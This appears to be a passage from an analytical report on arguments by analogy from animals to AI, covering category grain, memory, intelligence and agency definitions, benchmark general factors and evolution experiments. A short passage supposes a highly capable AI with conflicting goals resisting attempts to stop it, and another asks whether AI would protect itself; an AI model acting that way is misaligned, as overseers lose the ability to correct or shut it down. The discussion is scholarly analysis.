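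Weiskopf also defends the practice of using a coarse category for a function and fine categories for its mechanisms. He calls two taxonomies aligned when each higher-level category corresponds to exactly one lower-level category, and unaligned otherwise. Lateral inhibition, in which active receptors dampen their neighbours' signals, can call for either arrangement:

- To explain why an animal sees Mach bands at all, it is enough that its visual system uses lateral inhibition of some sort. Both descriptions are coarse, and they are aligned.
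- To explain the exact appearance of the bands, we need the exact strength and reach of the inhibition. Both descriptions are fine, and again they are aligned.
- To find out how a newly studied retina produces inhibition, a researcher may list several possible mechanisms and rule them out one by one, for example by seeing how the retina responds to a drug. One coarse function now corresponds to many fine mechanisms, so the taxonomies are unaligned.

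The researcher in the last case has made no mistake. Until there is evidence, it would be wrong to assume that only one mechanism could produce the outcome.

Rupert (2022), in *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration*, goes further and doubts that the sciences form neat levels. He cites a case in which modellers started with a model of the clock inside a single neuron and added equations for the influence of other neurons. If good models routinely combine scales like this, we can't object to an argument merely because it describes some things more finely than others.

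This matters for step 3 of the argument from biology to AI, the claim that mechanisms other than the biological one can produce the outcome. Step 3 pairs one outcome with several mechanisms described in more detail, and Weiskopf's defence covers that pairing.

### The same word for two outcomes

Bechtel and Mundale were not writing about analogies between animals and machines, and to apply their diagnosis there we have to change it. They objected to a mismatch between descriptions of the mind and descriptions of the brain. In an argument by analogy, the harmful mismatch is between two descriptions of the outcome itself. A coarse description is used to prove that the outcome recurs in AI, and a fine one supplies the conclusion. Here is an example:

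1. A language model retrieves information according to context.
2. Human memory retrieves information according to context.
3. Human memory fades with time.
4. So the model's memory will fade with time.

Line 1 is true of transformers and places them on the contextual-retrieval rung of the memory ladder. Line 2 places people on the same rung. So the two belong to one category, but that category also includes a person with a well-organized notebook.

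Line 3 is also true, but it is about human memory in particular. People have contextual retrieval among many other features, and nothing in the first two lines suggests that it is what makes their memories fade. If it were, notebook entries would fade too.

In line 4, "the model's memory" can only mean contextual retrieval, because that is all line 1 established. The claim about fading comes from line 3, where "memory" meant the whole human system. The argument looks valid because it uses the same word for both.

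Mixing the grains can cause a large error. With the invented probabilities from the start of the report, it means multiplying the coarse outcome's 0.95 chance of recurring by the fine outcome's predictive gain of 0.7, which gives 0.665. This is 35 times the correct figure for the coarse outcome (0.019) and 95 times the correct figure for the fine one (0.007).

### Rewriting the argument at one grain

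If we keep to contextual retrieval throughout, the argument becomes:

1. A language model retrieves information according to context.
2. In any system that does so, what comes back depends on the cue.
3. So what the model retrieves will depend on the cue.

This is valid, but line 2 is close to a definition. We should still expect mix-ups between similar items, because a cue that matches two stored items equally well cannot determine which of them is wanted. This is worth knowing about a language model, but it applies just as much to people and search engines, and it gives us no reason to expect that anything will fade.

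The alternative is to use a finer category throughout:

1. A language model retrieves information according to context from records that weaken with time.
2. Systems of this kind recall old items less well than new ones.
3. So the model will recall old items less well than new ones.

This conclusion is much closer to the original one, but now line 1 is false of an ordinary transformer. The keys and values it stores for earlier text do not weaken while the user is away. Someone who returns to a saved conversation after a week gives the model the same text as before. What the model learned in training doesn't fade either, because its weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. A transformer may still overlook items in the middle of a long text, but that depends on their position, not on how long ago they arrived.

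We may also have chosen the wrong fine category. If people forget mainly because later material interferes with earlier material, then time matters only because it brings more to learn. The relevant category would then be "systems in which new items interfere with old ones". A Mamba model might belong to it, since its internal state has a fixed size and has to make room for each new piece of text. A store of n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so it can't keep a complete record of more than n bits of random input. We can therefore predict that such a model will lose something if the text is long enough. But this prediction follows from counting states and doesn't depend on evidence about human forgetting.

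### Keeping the category constant

These examples suggest that the category named in the recurrence premise must be the one that supports the projection. If fading accompanies interference between items, we have to show that the AI system has interference, not just "memory" in some weaker sense.

We can follow this rule even if Zerilli is right. Bechtel and Mundale's advice requires us to compare the grain of a psychological category with the grain of a neural one, and there may be no scale for doing that. The rule only requires two premises to use the same category. To check, we can replace a word such as "memory" with its full definition wherever it appears. In the first argument above, the definition needed to make line 1 true differs from the one needed to make line 3 support the conclusion. The same check works for "goal" in arguments from evolution to AI.

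It is safe to prove recurrence for a finer category than the projection uses if the projected property belongs to every member of the coarser category, because anything in the finer category is also in the coarser one. But most projections are only probable. Most birds can fly, and penguins are birds, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a penguin can probably fly. If we know that an AI system belongs to a finer category, we need to ask how common the property is in that category.

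The rule also applies to arguments that a machine lacks some ability. Human memory fades and a transformer's records do not, so the transformer lacks memory if the outcome is defined to include fading. This difference does not justify concluding that the transformer has no memory of any kind, because it does not show that the transformer lacks contextual retrieval. Any prediction that depends only on contextual retrieval still stands.

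## What follows from calling a system intelligent or an agent

Intelligence and agency are the outcomes people most often carry over from animals to AI. Someone who calls a machine intelligent usually wants to infer that it will do well on tasks nobody has given it yet, while calling it an agent is meant to support the inference that it will keep pursuing a goal when things go wrong. These inferences are fairly safe for people and many animals, but the definitions of both words range from coarse to fine, and they don't all support the same inferences about a machine.

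### Three definitions of intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) discusses the formula behind this definition, which multiplies a system's performance in each environment by a weight for that environment and adds up the results. The formula has no terms for brains, learning or language, so crows, chess programs and thermostats all get a score.

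The weights given to different environments can decide which system scores higher. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked, which works well on featureless ground and badly in a forest. In an invented example, an ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, and a mouse scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the mouse scores higher, 0.55 to 0.5. With weights of 0.8 for the desert and 0.2 for the forest, the ant scores higher, 0.74 to 0.46.

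Oldenburg and colleagues use the ants to illustrate pluralism, the view that intelligence consists of many different abilities that we can't rank on one scale. They point out that pluralism has its own difficulty, because if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and calling a species intelligent explains nothing.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" more narrowly, to mean whatever makes people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

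*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a much finer definition, under which an AI system has general intelligence if it matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper lists ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

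Every current AI system meets Legg and Hutter's definition to some degree, and a language model that can operate a computer meets it in far more environments than a chess program does. Neither of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested met their definition, though both are now old and newer models would probably score higher. The psychologists' sense is harder to apply because it concerns differences within a group, not the performance of a single system.

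### The general factor in people

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests rise and fall together, and proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain this. To measure it, researchers look for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this sum captures a share of

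(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 46%. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the usual figure for people is between 40% and 60%. Factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and *g* helps predict people's education, health and performance at work.

Krakauer distinguishes this well-established statistical pattern from a single mental capacity that would cause it. The existence of such a capacity is not well established. Each test may draw on many small processes, some of which it shares with other tests. Abilities may also help one another to develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history. Either explanation would account for test scores rising together without a single capacity causing them to. The same pattern could therefore appear in AI systems for reasons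 unrelated to its cause in people.

### The general factor in language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. Besides Krakauer, three others did this in 2026: Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*; Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*; and Zhu, in *One Capability or Many?*

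| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation |

(Shared variation leaves out whatever is peculiar to a single test, so the percentages aren't all comparable. Zhu counts the same model at two effort settings as two models.)

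The pattern carries over, and it seems to be stronger in language models than in people. But these groups of models are very mixed. A group of people aged from five to twenty-five would also show a strong general factor, because the older ones would do better on nearly every test. Newer language models have a similar advantage over older ones because they are usually larger and have learned from more data.

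Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of two independent parts. One part depends on the scale of training and has a variance of 3, and the other depends on work that the developer did for that test alone and has a variance of 1. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.75, and the first factor of ten such tests will account for 77.5% of the variation. Yet among models trained at the same scale, a model's score on one test would not help predict its scores on the others.

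Some of the real factor seems to come from scale and time. When Kearns adjusted for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date and found a fall from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Much of the pattern remained in all three cases. Shared training data could explain some of what remained, since most models learn from overlapping internet text. Developers also tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks.

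Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In a statistical model that accounts for size, the factor splits into two, which explain 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But that model also rescales the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, and the rescaling alone produces almost the same split (41% and 37%). The split is therefore poor evidence about size, and the drop in the correlations is better evidence.

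*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document understanding and social and ethical judgment. Zhu points out that this number depends on the analyst's rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening, because its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among those released since September 2024. The second figure is based on only four models.

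Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI also found a small second factor on which Anthropic's Claude models score highly. Models that score highly on it tend to be better at tasks that involve taking actions and worse at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's extensive work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

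The general factor is still useful for prediction, whatever causes it. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks and tried to predict each model's score from its average on the other eleven. This accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release date and scale alone. But the prediction is from AI systems to other AI systems, and it doesn't use the evidence that *g* predicts how people do at work.

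A general factor can also hide a weakness that every model has. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a group scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no effect on the factor. A model could therefore score highest in the group on general ability and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. People who do very well on most mental tests can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, so we wouldn't think to check whether the model can.

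### Uneven ability

The same test can also be hard for people and models for different reasons. In one test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, a token is hidden in one of several boxes and the player opens them one at a time. Once found, the token moves to a box that has not held it before. On a hard version with pictures, eleven people averaged 0.88 out of 1. They had trouble remembering what had happened, and did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero because they had trouble using information they had been given. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

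Two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse in roughly the same conditions as people did. The other eight showed no such resemblance, or even did relatively better where people did worse. Stronger models may fail in more human ways, but two models and eleven people are too few to tell.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) deals with uneven abilities by comparing a system with a sample of people on ten separate faculties, which gives a profile instead of a single score. The profile makes it harder to infer an untested ability from a tested one.

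The same problem could arise outside the laboratory. Suppose a company's driverless cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers on the same roads. We would expect a person with that record to stop when the police close a road, because people avoid crashes and notice closures by paying attention and understanding what is going on. In a car's software, the two abilities may come from different parts of the training, so a car could be very good at avoiding collisions and still drive into a closure. We could not predict from the crash figures alone how it would behave when the police close a road.

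### What "agent" predicts

Agency also has definitions of different grain:

- **Attributed goals:** we can predict what the system does by supposing that it has a goal.
- **Task pursuit:** the system works towards a goal over many steps and changes its plan when a step fails.
- **Standing goals:** the system has lasting goals of its own, which it pursues in many situations without being asked, as a hungry animal looks for food.

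A thermostat meets the first definition, since supposing that it "wants" the room to be 20 degrees lets us predict that it will turn on the heating when the room is colder. Language models that write and test software meet the second but not obviously the third, since they usually get their goal from a user and stop when they have finished.

In animals, intelligence and goal-directed behaviour go together. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, so natural selection favours it only if it helps the animal survive and have offspring. An animal that could solve problems but never tried to get anything would use that energy and time without benefit.

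Developers first trained language models to predict text, which a system can get better at without pursuing anything in the world. The early conversational models could explain how to plan a journey but would not do anything about it unless someone asked. They had intelligence without the goal-directedness that accompanies it in animals. Developers later trained models to act as agents, largely because customers wanted work done, so the two now often appear together. Someone reasoning from animals might have expected this eventually, but would have been wrong about the first models.

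*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of general AI built on human mental tests exclude autonomous agency. A system could in principle score 100% on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still only answer questions.

If we know only that a system has a goal in the first, coarse sense, we can predict that it will tend to do what serves the goal. This is one of Shapiro's dull laws. The second definition supports better predictions. If a coding agent finds that a program won't run, we can expect it to look for the cause and try something else without step-by-step instructions, though we still don't know how hard it will try.

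*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure goal-directedness, which it treats as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has, as distinct from how well it performs. A model may fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability but doesn't use it. To separate the two, the researchers test the model on subtasks, work out what it is capable of, and compare this with what it does on the whole task.

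For example, suppose a model has to estimate the height of a block, and each measurement is typically off by 1 centimetre. The average of 16 independent measurements would typically be off by a quarter of a centimetre. A model that can measure and average but stops after one measurement has not fully used its ability, and its estimate will be about four times less accurate than it could have been. A second model that measures less precisely, with a typical error of 2 centimetres, but averages 16 measurements would be more goal-directed and also more accurate, with a typical error of half a centimetre. A test of performance alone would not show whether effort or skill made the difference.

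Behaviour can also mislead us about which goal a system has, or whether it represents one at all. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall can get out of many mazes, and so can one that uses a map to look for the exit. If we rearrange the walls, the first may go round in circles while the second finds a new route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests that change the environment with probes of the information inside the model. Systems that represent a goal and use that representation to choose their actions form a finer category than "agent". This category is also better for prediction, because we can say what such a system is likely to do in a new maze.

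Even this doesn't show that a system will try to keep itself running or hold on to its goal after the task is over. Animals protect themselves because those that didn't would have left few descendants. To make the same prediction about an AI system, we would need to know of something in its training or its goal that would lead it to protect itself.

### How many times has intelligence evolved?

Intelligence in animals may also tell us how hard it is to build AI. David Chalmers and Hans Moravec argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without any foresight, engineers should be able to produce something similar. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out one version of the argument roughly as follows:

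1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Premise 2 is the weak point. Suppose that human-level intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that one planet will still find that evolution produced them. Any species that can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve will find the same thing, whatever the answer, so we can't infer the answer from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

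Other intelligent animals are better evidence, because we could have existed without them. If crow-level intelligence were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find it only among our own ancestors and close relatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate lineage has a one-in-two chance of reaching this level if doing so is easy and a one-in-a-million chance if it is hard. Finding that crows reached it would then favour "easy" by 500,000 to 1.

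However, this is evidence about crow-level intelligence. If that level is easy to reach but the step from there to human-level intelligence is extremely hard, the chance of finding clever crows is still 0.5. Someone who counts crows and octopuses as intelligent and then concludes that human-level AI is within reach has used "intelligence" first in a broad sense that includes these animals, then in a narrower sense that requires human-level ability.

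In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. The first is that human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. The second is that it may be a hard step beyond what these animals can do. The third is that their common ancestor, something like a flatworm, may have had an unusually good basic design for a brain. In that case the selection effect returns, because we could not have evolved without that ancestor either, and the other animals inherited the same luck.

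How much all this supports premise 2 depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from our own existence. One approach, the self-indication assumption, favours theories on which there are more observers, so it favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biology. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on the common alternatives, intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve. But they think the animal evidence should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, because it rules out many ways in which evolving intelligence might be hard.

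Something that isn't hard for evolution may also take an enormous amount of computation to copy. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years' worth of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, before any reduction from a better search method. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers have since made rapid progress without repeating evolution, and the AI systems they have built are now much better evidence than crows of how hard AI is to build.

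How many times intelligence has evolved depends on how it is defined. If it means learning from experience, it may have evolved just once, in a common ancestor of crows, octopuses and apes. A stricter definition might require an animal to solve new problems about as well as a chimpanzee. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that crows and parrots can do this with brains of 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals, which lived about 324 million years ago, presumably could not, so by this definition intelligence evolved at least twice, and perhaps three times if the bar is low enough to include octopuses. If intelligence requires language and science, it has evolved only once, in humans.

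As the definition became finer, the number of separate origins therefore rose and then fell. A finer definition can't increase the number of species that qualify, but it may exclude their common ancestor, in which case the descendants that still qualify must have acquired the trait separately. The best evidence that an outcome arises easily may come from a definition that is neither very broad nor very fine.

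Recent research on brain circuits complicates the count for birds and mammals. Much of it concerns the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals:

- **Cell types:** *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* summarizes evidence that birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, while the excitatory neurons of the pallium have diverged.
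- **Layers and columns:** *Conscious birds* describes layers, columns and repeated circuits in the bird pallium that resemble those of the mammalian cortex, but only in areas that process the senses.
- **Features linked to complex thinking:** *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that evolved separately in the two groups. They are a large number of neurons in areas that combine information, a region similar to the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information, and a similar basis for working memory.

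If we define the outcome as complex thinking supported by those four features, it has two origins, but birds no longer qualify if we also require layers throughout the pallium. The shared inhibitory neurons come from a common ancestor, so they aren't evidence that anything evolved twice. Biologists still disagree about which regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes. If two regions turn out to come from the same ancestral region, some similarities that seem to have evolved separately may have been inherited.

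The review suggests that the four features may be hard to replace as a basis for complex thinking in birds. This is much more specific than "intelligence evolved more than once", but harder to apply to AI. Octopuses have no pallium and language models have no dopamine, so neither can have all four features as the review describes them.

### What coarse categories are good for

A coarse category is often enough to show that something is possible. Moravec compared the case of intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had achieved long before people did. Birds disproved the claim that nothing heavier than air could fly, even to people who didn't know how feathers worked, and even though aeroplanes would fly differently. In the same way, the human brain disproves the claim that no physical system can do mathematics. It doesn't quite prove that a silicon chip can, because neurons might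 have had some property that mathematics requires, but language models have already shown that chips can do mathematics too.

Coarse categories can also support rough expectations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so a model that beats another on one benchmark is likely to beat it on most others. It warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations, so the expectation is weaker for two models from the same month. The expectation may still be good enough for a company choosing which models to try first, if it then tests them on its own work.

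Some arguments about the dangers of AI need no finer description of a system than "intelligent" or "an agent". Suppose that a system is far better than people at achieving goals in almost every environment, and that its goals conflict with ours. It would probably be hard to stop, because people trying to stop it are part of its environment. The argument doesn't require the system to forget, learn or feel as people do. Adding such details would make the argument apply to fewer systems without making its conclusion more likely.

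The argument requires a very high level of ability, and it is easy to assume that a system has that much just because it has some intelligence. Anyone can switch off a chess program, even though it achieves goals and beats every human player.

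## Measuring recurrence and predictive gain at each grain

Whether any grain suits a biological precedent depends on how often the outcome recurs at each grain and how well it predicts other properties at that grain. Biologists have measured recurrence at several grains in bacteria and fruit flies, and neuroscientists have counted how many simulated circuits can produce a lobster's digestive rhythm. This work shows how quickly recurrence can fall as a description gets finer, though none of it concerns AI.

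### Bacteria in the heat

For *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012), Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues grew 115 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone at 42.2°C, the highest temperature at which populations could persist in the experiment. After 2,000 generations, they sequenced one genome from each population. Every population had become fitter, and their average fitness, measured in competition with the ancestor, was 1.42 times the ancestor's.

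At this coarse grain, the outcome recurred in all 115 cases. The researchers then compared the genetic changes in each pair of lines, excluding one line that mutated unusually fast.

| What two lines might share | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The same mutation | 2.6% |
| A mutation in the same gene | 20.2% |
| A mutation in the same operon (neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
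| A mutation in the same functional unit (such as a group of proteins that work together) | 31.5% |

(The figure for mutations leaves out those that alter a gene without altering its protein. The functional units cover only about 36% of all the mutations, so that figure is less complete than the others.)

Going from functional units to genes removes about a third of the overlap, while going from genes to single mutations removes nearly nine-tenths of what remains. The gene *ybaL* shows why. It had mutated in 65 of the 114 lines, so two lines picked at random would both have a mutation there about 32% of the time. But some lines had a changed letter, others had a deletion, and one had a piece of foreign sequence in the middle of the gene. Disabling *ybaL* seems to help in the heat, and many different mutations can disable a gene. Tenaillon and colleagues estimated from the number of repeats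 that the 400 single-letter mutations they saw in the most affected genes came from a pool of at least 850 possible ones.

Some very detailed outcomes did recur. Eighteen lines had a mutation at the same position in the gene *rpoB*, and 69% of the large deletions were identical in at least two lines. Many of those deletions ended at mobile stretches of DNA, and a cell can easily lose the DNA between two copies of such a stretch. The lines had inherited these copies from their common ancestor, so these deletions did not recur independently.

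The study also gives some evidence of predictive gain. The genes *rpoB* and *rpoC* code for parts of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and *rho* codes for a protein that stops the copying. Every line had a mutation in at least one of these three genes, but lines with a mutation in *rho* tended not to have one in the other two. Mutations in a fourth gene, *rpoD*, occurred only in lines that already had a mutation in *rpoB* or *rpoC*. If a line has no mutation in either, we can predict that it has none in *rpoD*. We couldn't predict this from the line's fitness, because lines with and without a mutation in *rpoB* or *rpoC* were equally fit on average.

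The gene-level description therefore recurred fairly often and supported a prediction that the coarse description did not. This counts against Premise 3 of the dilemma, that no grain in between does well on both. The researchers drew the pattern from the same data that support it, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new lines would be. But they mention an earlier heat experiment in which a mutation in *rho* appeared and none followed in *rpoB* or *rpoC*.

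### How much the starting point matters

Fruit flies show the same general pattern. Schlötterer (2023), in *How predictable is adaptation from standing genetic variation?*, reviews an experiment in which ten populations descended from flies caught in Florida spent 60 generations in a hot laboratory. All ten changed in the same direction. They laid more eggs, and their fat content and carbon dioxide output changed. Selection favoured 99 blocks of DNA, but each block spread in only five populations on average, and only one spread in all ten.

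When researchers in the same laboratory repeated the experiment with flies from Portugal, the genetic changes were highly repeatable, and a small number of strongly favoured genes accounted for most of the adaptation. Schlötterer concludes that the repeatability of genetic changes depends heavily on the founding population and much less on the conditions the flies face. The rate at which recurrence falls as the descriptions get finer therefore varies, even for one species in one laboratory.

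Recurrence at the finest grain can also disappear when populations start out different. In another fruit fly species, populations from separate places became alike in many traits as they adapted to the laboratory. Researchers sequenced two of these populations that had converged quickly and found no overlap in the DNA variants that selection had favoured.

*Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) reviews such experiments and finds that genes and operons usually recur more often than single mutations. The exceptions are cases where only a few mutations help. For example, two lines of a virus that infects bacteria each acquired more than a dozen helpful mutations and shared half of them. *E. coli* exposed to the antibiotic trimethoprim became resistant through mutations in one gene and the DNA that switches it on, in nearly the same order each time.

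The *E. coli* lines that evolved in the heat had the same ancestor, food and chemistry. An AI system shares none of these with an animal, so we should expect detailed biological outcomes to recur in AI less often than they did in these experiments. An outcome described in terms of genes can't recur in AI at all. The exceptions suggest that a detailed outcome might still recur where a task has few good solutions. Separately trained neural networks do sometimes develop similar internal features.

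### Counting lobster circuits

The lobster simulation by Astrid Prinz and colleagues gives a different kind of measurement. It starts from a large set of possible mechanisms and counts how many still produce the outcome as the description gets stricter. The researchers tried five or six strengths for each of seven connections, and five or six versions of each of three model neurons. This gave 20,250,000 circuits. (Weiskopf gives the total as two million, but then the 452,516 circuits that passed the stricter test would be far more than 11% of 20% of the total.)

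A circuit counted as having roughly the right rhythm if its bursts of activity came in the right order, and 20% did. Only 2.2% of all the circuits passed the stricter test, which also required them to match recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst. The researchers then chose three of these circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others that came within 10% of each one on all 15 features. Each had between 207 and 633 matches, or roughly one to three in every 100,000 circuits.

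Even among circuits with nearly identical rhythms, most connections varied over the whole range of strengths tried. In a modelling study of the same rhythm, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the circuits' 15 settings also spanned more than 94% of the permitted range, even when the circuits had to match on timing.

The share of circuits that pass such tests depends on which circuits the researchers try. If Prinz and colleagues had included more extreme connection strengths, a smaller share would probably have worked. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues doubted that searching a database of models can show how much real circuits vary, and concluded that the question was still open.

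In *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network*, two of these critics, Szűcs and Selverston, also looked for the variation in real lobsters. They reasoned that if each animal reaches the rhythm through its own balance of electrical currents, blocking one current should disrupt each animal's rhythm differently. When they blocked a potassium current in 12 lobsters, the rhythm sped up by 53% on average, with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points. Blocking either of two types of connection between the neurons also had similar effects across animals. They concluded that lobsters tightly control these properties. However, other researchers have measured three- or fourfold differences between animals in some currents. Szűcs and Selverston think these differences may partly reflect the neurons' earlier activity.

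The simulation therefore shows how many mechanisms could produce the rhythm, which is relevant to step 3 of the argument from biology to AI. It doesn't show how often an actual process would produce the rhythm, because evolution, engineers and training algorithms don't pick circuits at random from a list.

A later study of one neuron from this circuit shows what a useful intermediate description might look like. In *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008) isolated the neuron from the rest of the circuit in six lobsters. Its average interval between spikes differed by a factor of three or more from one animal to another, so the exact interval did not recur. But when they raised the current flowing into the cell, the bursts got longer and the gaps between them got shorter in all six. This trend is much more informative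 than "fires in bursts", because we can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to a current that nobody has tried.

Not every trend recurred in all six neurons. The number of bursts per second rose with the current in three, fell in one and did not clearly change in the other two. We could not have known in advance which trend would recur. All six were the same type of neuron in related animals, so the study gives no example of independent recurrence.

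### Combining recurrence and predictive gain

The earlier formula for what a precedent is worth multiplied the probability of recurrence by the predictive gain. A fuller version also allows for the chance that a regularity found in animals fails in machines. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose we want to know whether a future AI system will have some further property, such as confusing an old fact with a similar new one. Let

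- *r* be the chance that the system falls in the category
- *s* be the chance that the regularity found in biology carries over to an AI system in that category
- *p* be the probability of the further property inside the category, if the regularity carries over
- *q* be the probability of the further property otherwise.

The probability that the system has the property is then

r × s × p + (1 − r × s) × q = q + r × s × (p − q).

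Without the precedent, we would have estimated *q*, so the precedent shifts our estimate by r × s × (p − q). Suppose *s* is 1 and *q* is 0.30.

| Category | *r* | *p* | Shift | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.0475 | 0.3475 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fine | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.0195 | 0.3195 |

The middle category gives by far the largest shift, although the coarse one is more likely to recur and the fine one predicts better. But if *p* for the middle category is 0.40 instead of 0.70, its shift falls to 0.05, which is hardly more than the coarse category's, and no grain gives a large shift.

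The shift therefore depends on how early the predictive gain arrives as we make the description finer. Let *g* stand for grain, from 0 for the coarsest description to 1 for the finest, and suppose that *r* = 1 − *g* and that the predictive gain is 0.6 × *g*ⁿ. If *n* is 1, the gain grows steadily, and the shift reaches 0.15 at the halfway point. If *n* is 5, most of the gain arrives near the fine end, where the outcome seldom recurs, and the shift never gets above about 0.04. The dilemma holds for a given outcome only if the gain arrives late, as in the second case.

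Since *p* − *q* can't be more than 1, the shift can't exceed *r*. In the example, a fine category with a 3% chance of recurring can't move our estimate by more than three percentage points, however much we learn about the animals in it. New findings about human memory strengthen a precedent only if they apply to a category that an AI system has a reasonable chance of belonging to.

The table assumes that *s* is 1, which is generous, because a regularity may not carry over. GPT-5, for example, arguably belonged to the category "scores highly on most mental tests", but it lacked the long-term memory that people in that category nearly always have. If the regularity has only an even chance of carrying over, the shift for the middle category falls from 0.20 to 0.10. A category that includes the cause of the regularity will usually have a higher *s*. Lateral inhibition, for instance, should exaggerate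 edges in a silicon retina as well as in a crab's eye, because the exaggeration follows from the operation itself. But requiring the cause also makes the category finer, so *r* may fall as *s* rises.

A small shift can still matter if the property is rare and serious. Suppose *q* is 0.001, and a coarse category has an *r* of 0.95 and a *p* of 0.02. The shift is only 0.018, less than any in the table, but it makes the property 19 times as likely as before. Someone deciding whether to take precautions might care about this a great deal, but they would first need good evidence that *p* is 0.02. If it were 0.01, the shift would be only about half as large.

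### Too few cases

The fine category's *p* of 0.95 may also be more than anyone could know. Detailed categories have few known members, and a handful of cases can't establish a high probability. A standard way to allow for this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. If *k* out of *n* known cases have a property, the rule gives the next case a probability of

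(k + 1) / (n + 2).

If both of two known cases have the property, the probability for a third is only 3/4. Lowering *p* from 0.95 to 0.75 reduces the shift for the fine category from 0.0195 to 0.0135. Reaching 0.95 would take 18 cases without an exception.

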